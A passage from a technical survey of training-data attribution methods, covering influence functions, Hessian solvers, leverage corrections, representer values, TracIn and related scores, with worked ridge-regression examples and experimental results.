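∇R(w_ε) + ε∇L_j(w_ε) = 0.

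Since this holds for every small ε, the left-hand side doesn't change as ε changes. Differentiating it with respect to ε gives

[∇²R(w_ε) + ε∇²L_j(w_ε)] dw_ε/dε + ∇L_j(w_ε) = 0.

At ε = 0 the weights are ŵ and the term ε∇²L_j vanishes. With H for the Hessian of the average loss at ŵ, this leaves

dw_ε/dε = −H⁻¹∇L_j(ŵ).

A step against ∇L_j reduces the loss on example j. Multiplying by H⁻¹ lengthens the step in directions where the average loss is flat and shortens it where the loss curves sharply, because there the other examples resist the change. The chain rule then gives the rate of change of the loss on a held-out example v:

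dL_v(w_ε)/dε = −∇L_v(ŵ)ᵀH⁻¹∇L_j(ŵ).

Deleting example j corresponds to ε = −1/n, so the estimated deletion effect is (1/n)∇L_vᵀH⁻¹∇L_j.

Koh and Liang used the same argument to estimate the effect of correcting an example instead of deleting it. They moved the weight ε from the old version of the example to the new one, which replaces ∇L_j with the difference between the two versions' gradients.

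The derivation requires ŵ to be a true minimum, since otherwise the gradient at ε = 0 is not zero. It also requires the loss to be twice differentiable with a positive definite Hessian, so that it curves upwards in every direction. H has no inverse if the loss is flat in some direction, and H⁻¹ reverses the step in any direction where the loss curves downwards. A ridge or logistic readout with λ > 0 meets these conditions once training has converged, but a neural network usually doesn't.

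### Computing influence without forming the Hessian

The logistic model that Koh and Liang trained on ten classes of handwritten digits has 7,840 weights, so its Hessian H has about 61 million entries. For a network with a million weights, H would have a trillion. Koh and Liang avoided building this matrix by computing only its products with vectors. The product Hu is the rate at which the gradient changes as the weights move in direction u. Automatic differentiation can compute Hu for one example in about the time it takes to compute an ordinary gradient.

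The vector s_v = H⁻¹∇L_v minimises ½tᵀHt − ∇L_vᵀt over t, because setting the derivative to zero gives Ht = ∇L_v. The method of conjugate gradients can find s_v using only products of H with a vector. It needs up to p steps for an exact answer, where p is the number of weights, but far fewer usually give a good approximation. Each step passes over all n training examples.

The other solver is LiSSA, which Agarwal, Bullins and Hazan developed for optimisation. It uses the series

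H⁻¹ = I + (I − H) + (I − H)² + …

With a single weight and a curvature of 0.5, the series is 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …, which adds up to 1/0.5 = 2. With a curvature of 3, it is 1 − 2 + 4 − 8 + …, which diverges, so the user must first scale the loss down until no example's curvature exceeds 1. The series converges slowly when the curvature is very low. At 0.01, it takes about 460 terms to come within 1% of the answer.

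LiSSA saves computation by using the Hessian H_i of one randomly chosen training example at each step instead of H. It starts from s = ∇L_v and repeatedly updates s to ∇L_v + s − H_i s. The result is noisy and is correct on average only in the limit of many steps, so Koh and Liang averaged several runs. For the digit model, they used ten runs of 5,000 steps, or 50,000 single-example products in total, which is fewer than conjugate gradients need for one step over the 55,000 training images. A single run was enough to identify the most influential images.

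Once s_v is known, the influence of every training example j on v is −s_vᵀ∇L_j, so each row of the influence matrix takes one solve. The influence on the total loss over a validation set also takes only one solve, because the held-out gradients can be summed first. Hammoudeh and Lowd report that a single solve can take several hours for a deep network, and that with many held-out examples retraining may take less computation, because the same retrained models can be reused for all of them. They also describe a later method by Schioppa and colleagues that keeps only the dominant directions of the Hessian and runs three to four orders of magnitude faster.

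When the Hessian has negative eigenvalues, Koh and Liang add a small multiple of the identity matrix to it, which they call damping. This has the same effect as an extra ridge penalty around the current weights. With damping of 0.01, the step in a direction with curvature 1 barely changes, but the step in a direction with curvature 0.001 becomes 11 times smaller. The damped score gives less weight to the directions in which the data constrain the model least. Hammoudeh and Lowd note that damping is hard to tune because there may be no true deletion effects to compare against, and that the solver can diverge if the damping is too small.

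Damping doesn't correct for training that stops before the minimum. Koh and Liang showed that in this case, a Newton step after reweighting example j has two parts. One continues the unfinished training and is the same for every j, and the other is approximately the influence term. The influence formula can therefore still compare examples when the weights are close to a minimum.

### What the inverse Hessian contributes

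For a logistic readout with labels +1 and −1, the rate of change of the held-out loss is

−y_v y_j · q_v · q_j · φ_vᵀH⁻¹φ_j,

where q_v and q_j are the probabilities that the model gives to the wrong label for v and j. Koh and Liang tested what each part contributes on their classifier of handwritten 1s and 7s. They took a test image of a 7 and compared the full score of each training image with scores that left something out.

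Without q_j, many training images received high scores although their full influence was close to zero. The model already fitted these images well, so their gradients were small.

Without H⁻¹, every training 7 appeared helpful and every training 1 harmful. Pixel values are never negative, so the inner product φ_vᵀφ_j can't be negative either, and the sign of the score depends only on the labels. With the full formula, many of the harmful images were 7s. Someone using the simpler score to find bad training data would have missed these.

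A small ridge regression example shows how the inverse Hessian can reverse the sign of an inner product. Suppose three training examples have features (1, 1), (1, 1) and (1, 2), with λ = 1, and the held-out example has features (1, 0). Its inner product with (1, 2) is 1, but the cross-leverage is −1/12. Raising the label of (1, 2) increases the readout's weight on the second feature, which is larger in that example than in the other two. The weight on the first feature falls to compensate on the other two examples, and this lowers the held-out prediction, which depends only on the first feature.

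Leaving out both q_j and H⁻¹ reduces the score to a scaled inner product between images, which matched the full influence poorly. Nearest-neighbour searches use this kind of similarity.

### The gap between influence and exact deletion

In ridge regression, with the loss on example j as half its squared error and the penalty kept separate, ∇L_j = −r_jφ_j and H = A/n. The factors of n cancel, and the influence function estimates that deleting example j changes the prediction on v by

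−M_vj r_j.

The exact change in prediction is −M_vj r_j/(1 − h_j). The influence function's estimate therefore always has the right sign but is too small, at 1 − h_j times the exact change.

The missing factor comes from the term ε∇²L_j in the derivation, which is the example's own contribution to the curvature. It vanishes at ε = 0 but not at ε = −1/n. Removing a fraction t of the example's weight changes the prediction by

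−M_vj r_j (t + h_j t² + h_j² t³ + …).

The influence function keeps the first term and sets t = 1. For the mislabelled pair in the running example, with leverage 0.6, the full series is 0.4 + 0.24 + 0.144 + …, which adds up to the true change of 1.0. In 2008, Debruyne and colleagues derived a related series for kernel regression to quickly estimate leave-one-out error when choosing settings such as λ. They computed a few terms and approximated the rest by dividing the last one by 1 − h_j.

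Converting the change in prediction, δ, into a change in held-out loss adds a second error. The chain rule treats the loss as linear in the prediction, so it drops the δ² term from the exact change, −2r_vδ + δ². The table shows the two errors separately, using squared loss without the factor of ½.

| Deleted pair | Prediction change: influence | Prediction change: exact | Loss change: influence | Loss change: exact prediction, straight-line loss | Loss change: exact |
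|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | −0.09 | −0.10 | +0.24 | +0.25 | +0.26 |
| (2, 2) | −0.36 | −0.48 | +0.95 | +1.29 | +1.53 |
| (3, 0), mislabelled | +0.40 | +1.00 | −1.07 | −2.67 | −1.67 |

Ignoring leverage and approximating the loss with a straight line both make the estimate too small for the two helpful pairs. For the harmful pair, ignoring leverage still makes the estimated improvement too small, but the straight line makes it too large. Correcting only for leverage gives a predicted fall of 2.67, which is impossible because the loss starts at 1.78 and can't go below zero. Estimating the new prediction first and then calculating its loss is safer.

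This may explain an asymmetry in later experiments. In *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) removed groups of training examples from logistic models and found that influence functions tended to underestimate the effects, except for groups whose removal was predicted to lower the test loss. Logistic loss also curves upwards, so a straight-line estimate overstates decreases in loss and understates increases.

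Ignoring leverage can also change the ranking of examples. Suppose that deleting example A, which has leverage 0.6, would improve a prediction by 1.0, and deleting example B, which has leverage 0.1, would improve it by 0.5. The influence function scores A at 0.4 and B at 0.45, so B ranks first even though A is more harmful.

For a ridge readout, the influence formula is exact for relabelling an example but not for deleting it. Changing label j by Δ leaves the features alone, so A stays the same and the prediction changes by exactly M_vjΔ. In the running example, correcting the third label from 0 to 3 raises the prediction by 0.4 × 3 = 1.2, to 1.87, which matches a full refit.

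With other training losses, the changing curvature described earlier adds another error. Koh and colleagues isolated it by comparing both the refitted model and the influence estimate with the result of a single Newton step on the remaining data. The difference between the refitted model and the Newton step is the curvature error. For a single deletion, the difference between the Newton step and the influence estimate is the missing leverage correction.

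The number of features affects which of these errors is larger. In the earlier logistic readout with one feature and ten examples, changing curvature caused more of the error than leverage did. Rubinstein and Hopkins studied logistic regression on Gaussian features, with p features and n examples, where n is much larger than p². For one deleted example, their bounds put the average curvature error in the weights at around p/n² and the leverage error at around p^1.5/n², up to logarithmic factors. The leverage error therefore grows faster with p, by a factor of √p, and only the leverage error has a simple correction.

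Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, made this correction by multiplying each example's influence by 1/(1 − h_j). In one test, they added a wrongly labelled image to the training set of a classifier for trucks and cars, and estimated how removing it would change the model's output for that image. Across many such images, the ordinary influence function tended to underestimate the change, while the rescaled one came much closer. In another test, they removed sets of examples from a dog-and-fish classifier with 2,048 features and 1,800 training images, and the ordinary influence function was accurate only under strong regularisation, which lowers every example's leverage.

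The correction takes little computation when the inverse Hessian is available, as it is for a readout of moderate size. Otherwise, each training example's leverage requires a separate solve, which removes the advantage of reusing s_v for the whole training set.

### Tests against retraining

Koh and Liang checked their estimates by deleting training images and retraining the model. For the ten-class digit model, they chose a test image that it misclassified and the 500 training images with the largest estimated influence on that image's loss. The estimated and actual changes in loss matched closely with both conjugate gradients and LiSSA.

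This was a favourable setting, since the model was convex and regularised, and there were seven times as many training examples as weights. The test also covered only the 500 images with the largest estimates. It shows that those estimates were accurate, but it would have missed an image with a large true effect and a small estimate.

Koh and Liang then tested the estimates on a small convolutional network with 2,616 weights, trained on a tenth of the digit data for 500,000 steps. The network had not reached a minimum and its Hessian was not positive definite, so they added a damping term of 0.01 to it. For the 100 most influential images, the correlation between estimated and actual changes in test loss was 0.86. They measured the actual changes by continuing to train the existing network for 30,000 steps without each image. A network trained from scratch without the image might have ended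 up with quite different weights, so the result is evidence about small changes near one solution. Hammoudeh and Lowd review later work in which greater width and depth made the estimates less accurate.

The last of these tests used a support vector machine, a linear classifier whose hinge loss is max(0, 1 − s), where s is the score for the correct label. This loss consists of two straight lines, so its second derivative is zero wherever it exists and only the penalty contributes to the Hessian. The influence function considerably overestimated the effects of deletion. Koh and Liang kept the weights trained with the hinge loss but calculated influence with a smooth approximation, t·log(1 + exp((1 − s)/t)), which approaches the hinge as t goes to zero. The correlation with actual retraining was 0.95 with t = 0.001 and 0.91 with t = 0.1.

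### Tracing wrong predictions to training examples

In a case study, Koh and Liang introduced a fault into hospital training data and tested whether influence scores could identify it. They used logistic regression with 127 features to predict whether diabetic patients would be readmitted within 30 days, and trained it on about 20,000 patients. The training data included 24 children under ten, three of whom had been readmitted. Koh and Liang removed 20 of the children who had not been readmitted, so that three of the remaining four were readmissions. The model then made wrong predictions for many children in the test set.

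The model's weights did not reveal the cause, because 14 other features had larger weights than the one marking a patient as a child. Koh and Liang then picked a random child whom the model had misclassified and calculated the influence of every training patient. The four children remaining in the training set were 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential examples. The three who had been readmitted were harmful to the prediction, and the fourth was helpful.

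The three children's records identified as harmful were correct. The error came from the 20 missing records, and the best fix would have been to restore them. Deleting the three records would have improved the prediction for the chosen child but removed the only evidence that children are ever readmitted. Influence scores can only rank the examples that are present, so when data are missing, they may point to valid examples that have become too important.

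The true effects of the four children may have been larger than estimated. When only four examples determine a weight, their leverages in an unpenalised fit average at least 1/4, and the influence function leaves out the correction this leverage requires. Penalising the fit would reduce this error.

In another experiment, Koh and Liang trained a readout on frozen features from Inception v3, an image network, to tell dogs from fish, using 900 images of each. They compared it with a support vector machine whose kernel measures the distance between raw pixels. Both models correctly classified a chosen image of a fish. In the kernel model, training images of fish close to it in pixel distance mostly helped, nearby dogs mostly harmed, and distant images had almost no influence. In the Inception readout, influence depended much less on pixel distance. Images of either class could help or harm,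 and some of the most helpful were dogs.

### Self-influence and mislabelled emails

The best-known experiment on finding bad labels in the 2017 paper ranked training examples by self-influence, the estimated effect of deleting an example on the loss for that same example, rather than by influence on held-out predictions. Koh and Liang took 4,147 training emails from the Enron spam dataset, flipped the labels of a random 10%, and trained a logistic model on word counts. They then simulated a person who inspects emails in a given order and corrects any flipped labels. Over 40 repeats with different flipped labels, inspecting emails in order of self-influence found the flipped labels sooner than inspecting them by training loss or at random, and test accuracy recovered faster.

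For ridge regression with halved squared error, the self-influence of example j is r_j²h_j, where r_j is its residual and h_j its leverage. Cook's distance is proportional to r_j²h_j/(1 − h_j)², so self-influence is essentially Cook's distance without the leverage correction.

In the running example, self-influence does better than training loss, which would rank the correctly labelled pair (2, 2) first. The self-influences of the three pairs are 0.03, 0.47 and 0.60, so the mislabelled pair ranks first by a small margin. Dividing by (1 − h_j)², as Cook's distance does, widens that margin by raising the top two scores to 3.75 for the mislabelled pair and 0.88 for the next.

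When the Hessian is positive definite, self-influence is never negative, which means the estimated loss on an example never falls when that example is deleted. Like Cook's distance, self-influence therefore can't separate harmful examples from helpful ones. A rare but correctly labelled email may score as high as a mislabelled one, and an example that damages many held-out predictions may score low if the model fits it well. In the spam test, the simulated inspector always knew the right label, so checking a correctly labelled email took some time but did no damage. A program that deleted the highest-scoring emails would also have removed unusual emails with correct labels.

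Self-influence averaged over the training set measures one aspect of generalisation. Koh and colleagues point out that the average increase in an example's loss after its deletion is the gap between leave-one-out error and training error. A high average indicates that the model's performance on each example depends heavily on having been trained on it, but the average doesn't identify which examples cause errors on new data.

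Self-influence also takes more computation than the influence on one held-out example. Each training example replaces v in its own score, so the solver has to run once per training example unless the inverse Hessian is available. This was manageable for a few thousand emails and a model with one weight per word.

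## Representer values and gradient products, from 2018

Starting in 2018, researchers proposed two kinds of score that are quicker to compute than influence functions because they avoid Hessian solves. A representer value is the part of an existing prediction that comes from one training example. A gradient product estimates how far a training step on one example moves the prediction or loss on another. *What Does Animal Re-Identification Learn?* (2026), a study of a network that recognises individual gorillas, places decompositions such as representer values in a separate family from methods that estimate the effect of deletion. But for a ridge readout, the scores in both families differ only in one matrix, and comparing these matrices shows what the quicker scores leave out.

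### The representer theorem

The idea behind representer values is older than their use on neural networks. *A Generalized Representer Theorem* (Schölkopf, Herbrich and Smola, 2001) covers any model whose weights minimise a training loss plus a penalty that strictly increases with the size of the weights. The loss can be any function of the labels and the predictions on the training examples. The paper proves that every minimiser w is a linear combination of the training feature vectors, w = Σ_j α_j φ_j.

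This follows from writing the weights as w = a + b, where a is a mixture of training feature vectors and b is orthogonal to all of them. The prediction on training example j is φ_jᵀa + φ_jᵀb = φ_jᵀa, so b has no effect on the training cost. It does affect the penalty, because ‖w‖² = ‖a‖² + ‖b‖². Setting a nonzero b to zero therefore lowers the total, so the minimiser has b = 0. Schölkopf and colleagues credit George Kimeldorf and Grace Wahba with the original theorem for squared loss, and extend it to a much wider range of costs and penalties. The theorem matters most when the feature vectors have infinitely many entries, since n coefficients are still enough to describe the solution.

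The theorem guarantees that a mixture exists, but it doesn't determine the coefficients. For the pair of identical examples discussed earlier, coefficients of 0.476 and 0.476 give the same readout as 0.952 and 0. Different coefficients can give the same readout whenever the kernel matrix K is singular, which it always is when there are more examples than features. The credit an example receives therefore depends on the rule used to choose the coefficients.

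### Splitting a network's output

Yeh and colleagues took the rule from the gradient of the loss. Let L_j be the loss on training example j, and suppose that the training objective is Σ_j L_j + (λ/2)‖w‖², where w holds the final-layer weights. At a stationary point the gradient with respect to w is zero:

Σ_j (∂L_j/∂ŷ_j) φ_j + λw = 0.

Solving for w and multiplying by φ_v gives

ŷ_v = Σ_j α_j φ_vᵀφ_j, with α_j = −(1/λ) ∂L_j/∂ŷ_j.

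For halved squared error, the derivative is −r_j, so α_j = r_j/λ, which is the dual coefficient of ridge regression. The argument works for any differentiable loss and requires only that the final layer be at a stationary point, so the earlier layers can be of any kind and the network need not have reached a global minimum.

A classifier has one output score per class, so each training example has one coefficient per class. With the usual cross-entropy loss, the coefficient for class c is (1 − q_jc)/λ if c is the example's label and −q_jc/λ if it isn't, where q_jc is the probability the model gives to class c. In many image networks the final features are never negative, so their inner products aren't either. The sign of a representer value then depends only on the training label. For example, a training image labelled "dog" always raises the score for "dog", even if the image is misleading.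 Koh and Liang found the same limitation when they dropped the inverse Hessian from their influence scores for handwritten 1s and 7s.

Ordinary training rarely ends at a stationary point of the loss with exactly this penalty. Yeh and colleagues therefore freeze the features and refit the final layer, starting from the trained weights. The refit minimises the cross-entropy between the new predicted probabilities and the original network's, plus the penalty. This problem is convex, so gradient descent with a line search solves it quickly. For a VGG-16 image network on CIFAR-10, with their λ set to 0.001, the whole procedure took less than a minute. The correlation between the network's probabilities and those rebuilt from the training terms was almost 1 on both training and test images. Most of these probabilities were close to 0 or 1, so the correlation mainly shows that the two versions predict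 the same class.

The refit replaces the training labels with the original network's outputs. The coefficient for class c becomes (p_jc − q_jc)/λ, where p_jc is the original network's probability and q_jc is the probability after the refit. A wrong label can therefore affect the representer values only through what the original network learned from it.

### One form for four scores

For a ridge readout, all the scores can be written as an estimate of how much the prediction on v changes when example j goes away:

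−φ_vᵀBφ_j r_j.

The methods all give expressions of the form −r_jφ_vᵀBφ_j and differ only in the matrix B. Minus the representer value is −r_jφ_vᵀφ_j/λ, so B = I/λ. The influence function gives −r_jφ_vᵀA⁻¹φ_j, so B = A⁻¹. Exact deletion gives the same expression divided by 1 − h_j. A gradient step of size η on the halved squared error of example j adds ηr_jφ_j to the weights, which raises the prediction on v by ηr_jφ_vᵀφ_j. Undoing that step reverses this change, so B = ηI.

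The table gives the four scores for the running example, in which the held-out pair is (2, 2) and the readout predicts 2/3.

| Score | Matrix B | (1, 1) | (2, 2) | (3, 0), mislabelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minus the representer value | I/λ | −1.33 | −5.33 | +6.00 |
| Influence function | A⁻¹ | −0.09 | −0.36 | +0.40 |
| Exact deletion | A⁻¹/(1 − h_j) | −0.10 | −0.48 | +1.00 |
| Undoing one gradient step, η = 0.01 | ηI | −0.01 | −0.05 | +0.06 |

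In the ridge matrix A = ΦᵀΦ + λI, ΦᵀΦ is the curvature from the training data and λI is the curvature from the penalty. Replacing A with λI turns the influence function into minus the representer value. A representer value thus includes only the penalty's curvature and ignores how the other examples constrain the fit and how their contributions would change if example j were removed.

The mislabelled pair has a representer value of −6, which nearly cancels the other two pairs' values of 1.33 and 5.33 and leaves a prediction of 0.67. The pair is harmful, because deleting it and refitting moves the prediction closer to the correct value of 2, though only by 1.0, to 1.67. Subtracting its term from the sum without refitting would instead move the prediction to 6.67 and raise the squared loss from 1.78 to 21.8.

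Representer values and final-layer gradient products both use a multiple of the identity matrix, so in a ridge readout they rank the training examples identically for any held-out prediction. This ranking matches the influence ranking if the features are uncorrelated and equally spread, because ΦᵀΦ is then a multiple of the identity. Real features are usually correlated, so the influence ranking can differ.

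### When a representer value matches the deletion effect

Let A₋ⱼ = A − φ_jφ_jᵀ be the ridge matrix without example j. By the Sherman–Morrison identity, A⁻¹φ_j/(1 − h_j) equals A₋ⱼ⁻¹φ_j, so the exact deletion effect is

−φ_vᵀA₋ⱼ⁻¹φ_j r_j.

If φ_j is orthogonal to every other training feature vector, then A₋ⱼφ_j = λφ_j, and the deletion effect is exactly minus the representer value. No other example affects the fit in the direction φ_j, so deleting example j removes its whole contribution.

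The earlier training set of 99 examples with features (1, 0) and one with (0, 1) shows both extremes. Suppose every label is 1, λ = 1 and the held-out features are (1, 1). The (0, 1) example has a representer value of 0.5, and deleting it lowers the prediction by exactly 0.5. The influence function estimates a drop of only 0.25, because the example's leverage is 1/2. Each of the other 99 examples has a representer value of 0.01, but deleting one lowers the prediction by about 0.0001, or 1/99 of that value. The influence function estimates this drop to within about 1%.

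The two quantities also nearly agree when λ is very large, because the penalty then makes up nearly all the curvature. In the running example, the representer value of the mislabelled pair is 1 + 5/λ times the size of its deletion effect, where 5 is the sum of the squared features of the other two pairs. The ratio is 6 at λ = 1 and 1.05 at λ = 100. But the model learns almost nothing at λ = 100, where the readout predicts 0.09 for an example whose correct value is 2.

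Weak penalties have the opposite effect. At λ = 0.01, the three representer values are about 129, 514 and −642, although the deletion effect of the mislabelled pair is only 1.28. The values still add up to a prediction of 0.71. With more examples than features, the residuals don't vanish as λ shrinks, so dividing them by λ produces huge terms that nearly cancel.

A representer value can even have the wrong sign. In the earlier example with training features (1, 1), (1, 1) and (1, 2), λ = 1 and held-out features (1, 0), the inner product with (1, 2) is 1. If that training example has a positive residual r, its representer value is +r, which suggests that deleting it would lower the prediction. Under the exact formula, deleting it raises the prediction by r/5, because its cross-leverage with the held-out example is negative.

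### Tests on CIFAR-10 and animal photographs

Yeh and colleagues first tested whether their coefficients could find bad labels. They flipped 40% of the labels in a CIFAR-10 training set of automobiles and horses and trained a logistic classifier on it, which cut test accuracy to 0.55. They then simulated an inspector who checked the training images in order and corrected the flipped labels, and they retrained the model at intervals. Over five random splits, sorting by the size of the coefficient |α_j| found about as many flipped labels as influence functions did, and both found more than a random order. The retrained models were more accurate with the coefficient order. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), a survey, interprets this as a sign that the coefficient order selects examples with more effect on the model.

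This test ranks training examples by |α_j|, which doesn't depend on any held-out prediction, so it doesn't show that representer values can identify examples that harm held-out predictions. In a logistic model, |α_j| is proportional to the probability given to the wrong label, so sorting by it gives the same order as sorting by training loss. The test supports checking badly fitted examples first, which analysts could already do without a decomposition. In Koh and Liang's earlier spam experiment, sorting by training loss revealed flipped labels more slowly than sorting by self-influence.

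In a second study, Yeh and colleagues did use individual predictions. They fine-tuned a ResNet-50 network on Animals with Attributes, a collection of animal photographs, and examined its errors on 181 test images of antelopes. The network misclassified 15 of them, 12 as deer. For all 12, the same four training images were among those that lowered the antelope score most. Each showed an antelope but was labeled as another animal in the picture, such as a zebra or an elephant. Yeh and colleagues concluded that these labels had taught the network to suppress "antelope" when a small antelope appeared beside a larger object. They suggested removing such images or allowing several labels per image.

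The explanation is plausible, and the four images do have incomplete labels. But the study did not include retraining without them, so we don't know whether they caused the errors. All 12 errors led to the same four images, but this may also be weaker evidence than it seems, because later work found that representer values often give nearly the same list of training images for every test image in a class.

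The clearest advantage of representer values over influence functions was speed. For one CIFAR-10 test image, influence functions took 267 seconds on average and representer values took 0.1 seconds, after a one-off refit of 7 seconds. For the animal photographs, the times were 173 and 0.19 seconds, with a refit of 12 seconds. Part of this gap comes from the choice of solver for influence functions. For a final layer of moderate size, the Hessian can be factorised once and reused for every test image, and each further score then takes little computation.

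Yeh and colleagues also found that for more than 300 of 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, the computed influence of every training image was exactly zero, so the training images could not be ranked. For about 200 more, the largest value was below 10⁻²⁸. Representer values did not have this problem. The main reason is that influence on the held-out loss contains the gradient of that loss, which is almost zero when the network is confident and correct. A representer value explains the score instead, so it does not contain this gradient. An influence function for the score would also avoid most of the zeros. For someone looking for harmful examples, a value near zero is often the right answer, since a small change in a confident, correct prediction hardly alters its loss.

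### Adding up training steps

*Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Garima, Liu and colleagues, 2020) introduced TracIn, which instead measures influence by following the training run. The ideal form of TracIn assumes that training uses one example at a time. The influence of example j on v is then the total fall in the loss on v over all the steps that use j. Summed over all training examples, these influences equal the whole fall in the loss on v between the start and end of training.

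A step on example j changes the weights by −η∇L_j, so to first order the loss on v falls by

η∇L_vᵀ∇L_j.

On a small digit classifier, the correlation between this estimate and the actual change in loss per step was 0.978. Recording every step would require choosing the held-out examples before training, so the practical version computes the product at a few saved checkpoints and adds the results. A positive score marks a proponent, Garima and colleagues' term for an example that lowers the held-out loss, and a negative score marks an opponent. These signs match those of deletion effects on the held-out loss.

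Following the steps also shows how a representer value builds up. Suppose that training starts from zero weights and repeatedly takes steps of size η on the ridge loss. The weights are then always a mixture of training feature vectors, and each step changes the coefficient of example j from c_j to

(1 − ηλ)c_j + ηr_j.

At each step, the penalty shrinks an example's old coefficient and the current residual adds to it. The two effects balance when c_j = r_j/λ, the representer coefficient. TracIn adds up past steps without shrinking them, so an example that the network fits badly at first and memorises later keeps its early TracIn score, but its representer coefficient falls with its residual.

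This difference may explain TracIn's best-known result. Garima and colleagues changed 10% of the CIFAR-10 training labels to the wrong class with the highest probability under a trained model, then trained a ResNet-56 network on the result. They ranked the training images by self-influence, or by |α_j| for the representer method, using only the final layer in each case. The first 20% of the TracIn ranking contained more than 80% of the wrong labels, compared with less than half for either influence functions or representer coefficients. The network had reached 99.6% accuracy on its training data, including the wrong labels, so the mislabelled images no longer stood out by the end of training, although they were still poorly fitted at earlier checkpoints.

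Memorisation can't be the only reason, because TracIn also did best on handwritten digits, where the network had learned few of the wrong labels. Different checkpoints also revealed different errors. On CIFAR-10, an early checkpoint ranked more mislabelled deer and frogs near the top, and a later one ranked more mislabelled trucks there.

Garima and colleagues argued that deletion is the wrong standard when the training set contains near-copies, since removing one copy has almost no effect even if the copies together are influential. Gradient products and representer values give credit to every copy. This helps find a whole group of bad examples but overstates the effect of removing any one of them. Garima and colleagues also objected that representer values explain a prediction, not its loss. Multiplying a value by the slope of the held-out loss would give a first-order loss score, but the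 running example shows how inaccurate that score could be when the terms are large.

### Two drawbacks and a proposed remedy

*Representer Point Selection via Local Jacobian Expansion for Post-hoc Classifier Explanation* (Sui, Wu and Sanner, 2021) described two drawbacks of representer values. The first is that they explain the refitted network instead of the original one, and the explanation depends on the penalty chosen for the refit. For one CIFAR-10 test image, penalties of 10⁻⁵, 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻² each put a different training image at the top of the list, and nothing in the original network determines which list is right.

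The second drawback is that the lists hardly depend on the test image. In one illustration, four test images with the same predicted class had the same three training images at the top, in the same order. Sui and colleagues traced this to the loss gradient, which gives a few badly fitted training examples such large coefficients that differences in their similarity to each test image rarely change the order. Such a ranking describes the class and can't explain why the network got a particular image wrong.

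Their remedy brings back the Hessian. It starts from the trained final-layer weights w, where the average gradient is roughly zero, and takes one small step uphill to nearby weights w*. Expanding the gradient around w* gives

w ≈ w* − (1/n) Σ_j H⁻¹∇L_j(w*),

where H is the Hessian of the average loss at w*. Multiplying by φ_v splits the prediction into one term per training example. Each term contains an equal share of the prediction at w*, φ_vᵀw*/n, and a separate part, −(1/n)φ_vᵀH⁻¹∇L_j(w*).

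The equal shares don't affect the ranking, so the order depends on the separate parts. The separate parts have the same form as an influence function for the prediction, with B = A⁻¹ in the case of least squares. Sui and colleagues noted the resemblance, and in their image examples the two methods picked mostly the same training images. The separate parts add up only to the small difference between the predictions at w and w*, so the method doesn't really divide the original prediction among the training examples. It produces different lists for different test images, and each list stayed the same across a twentyfold range of step sizes.

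The improvement in finding bad labels was small. With 20% to 30% of labels flipped, the new method found about 60 more wrong labels than the original after the inspector had checked 40% of the car and horse images, a gain of 3%. On film reviews the gain was about 1%. This test again ranked examples by their effect on themselves, so it could not measure the main benefit, a ranking suited to each held-out prediction.

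### Generalised representers

Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2023), in *Sample Based Explanations via Generalized Representers*, listed properties that the score should have. For example, a training example with no effect on its own prediction should have no effect on any other, and a small change in the held-out input should not cause a jump in the score. They proved that five such properties hold exactly when the score is a product α_jK(x_j, x_v), where α_j is the training example's importance to the model as a whole and K is a positive-definite kernel that measures its similarity to the held-out input.

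All four scores in the table above have this form, so the five properties don't distinguish them. A sixth property requires the scores to add up to the prediction. Representer values have this property, but so do other decompositions. For example, the prediction is a weighted sum of the training labels, so the products M_vj y_j also add up to it. In the running example, these products are 0.13, 0.53 and 0. The mislabelled pair's product is 0, while its representer value is −6.

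Tsai and colleagues then compared different choices of importance and similarity by retraining small networks on two-class problems. For each test example, they removed up to a tenth of the training set, starting with those with the most negative scores, and measured how much the prediction score rose. The table shows the average rise.

| Score | Digits | CIFAR-10 | Toxic comments | News |
|---|---|---|---|---|
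| Representer values | 2.51 | 1.65 | 0.37 | 0.86 |
| Final-layer similarity, importance added up over training | 3.44 | 2.26 | 1.34 | 2.14 |
| Influence function | 2.56 | 3.02 | 0.26 | 0.75 |
| TracIn | 4.20 | 2.84 | 1.59 | 2.18 |
| All-layer similarity, importance added up over training | 3.52 | 3.26 | 2.08 | 2.56 |
| Random removal | −0.50 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.19 |

The first two rows use the same final-layer similarity, but the second replaces the coefficients at the end of training with loss gradients summed over training. This raised the result on all four datasets and more than doubled it on both text datasets. Much of the weakness of representer values in trained networks therefore seems to come from the coefficient, which is small for any example the network has already fitted. Using gradients from all layers helped further, especially for text, and the choice of layer matters again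 in work on language models. These tests measure control over a prediction score, and raising that score is an improvement only if the score was too low.

*Representer Point Selection for Explaining Regularized High-dimensional Models* (Tsai, Yu and colleagues, 2023) derives a version of representer values for the L1 penalty λΣ_k|w_k|, which sets many weights to exactly zero. In the common form, a diagonal matrix B with entries |w_k|/λ weights the similarity between examples, so features with zero weight don't count towards it. On newsgroup posts, removing the examples with the most positive scores lowered the prediction score by 3.73 on average, compared with 2.47 for ordinary representer values and 2.58 for influence functions. Scoring the whole training set for one test post took 61 milliseconds, compared with 2.7 seconds for influence functions.

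*DualView* (Yolcu, Wiegand and colleagues, 2024) replaced the final layer with a support vector machine. Its coefficients are zero for training examples that it classifies with enough margin, so each explanation involves relatively few examples. Camporeale kept the ridge readout and used its full matrix of representer values to prune training sets.

### Replacing the inverse Hessian with the identity

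The simplest gradient product uses only the final weights and takes the inner product of the training example's gradient and the summed gradient of a validation set. *Revisit, Extend, and Enhance Hessian-Free Influence Functions* (Yang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) examines why this works as well as it does. As the damping in an influence function grows, the damped inverse Hessian approaches a multiple of the identity matrix, so the influence ranking approaches the ranking given by the inner product.

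Yang and colleagues argue that the inner product reliably shows whether an example helps or harms, even if its size is wrong. Their synthetic tests support this. In a logistic model with 10 flipped labels among 150 examples, the inner product and the influence function agreed almost perfectly. In a small neural network with 20 flipped labels among 200, the influence scores mixed good and bad examples, but the inner product still separated them. The sign reversal with correlated features shows that their claim can't hold in general, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the score becomes unreliable when the model is far from convergence.

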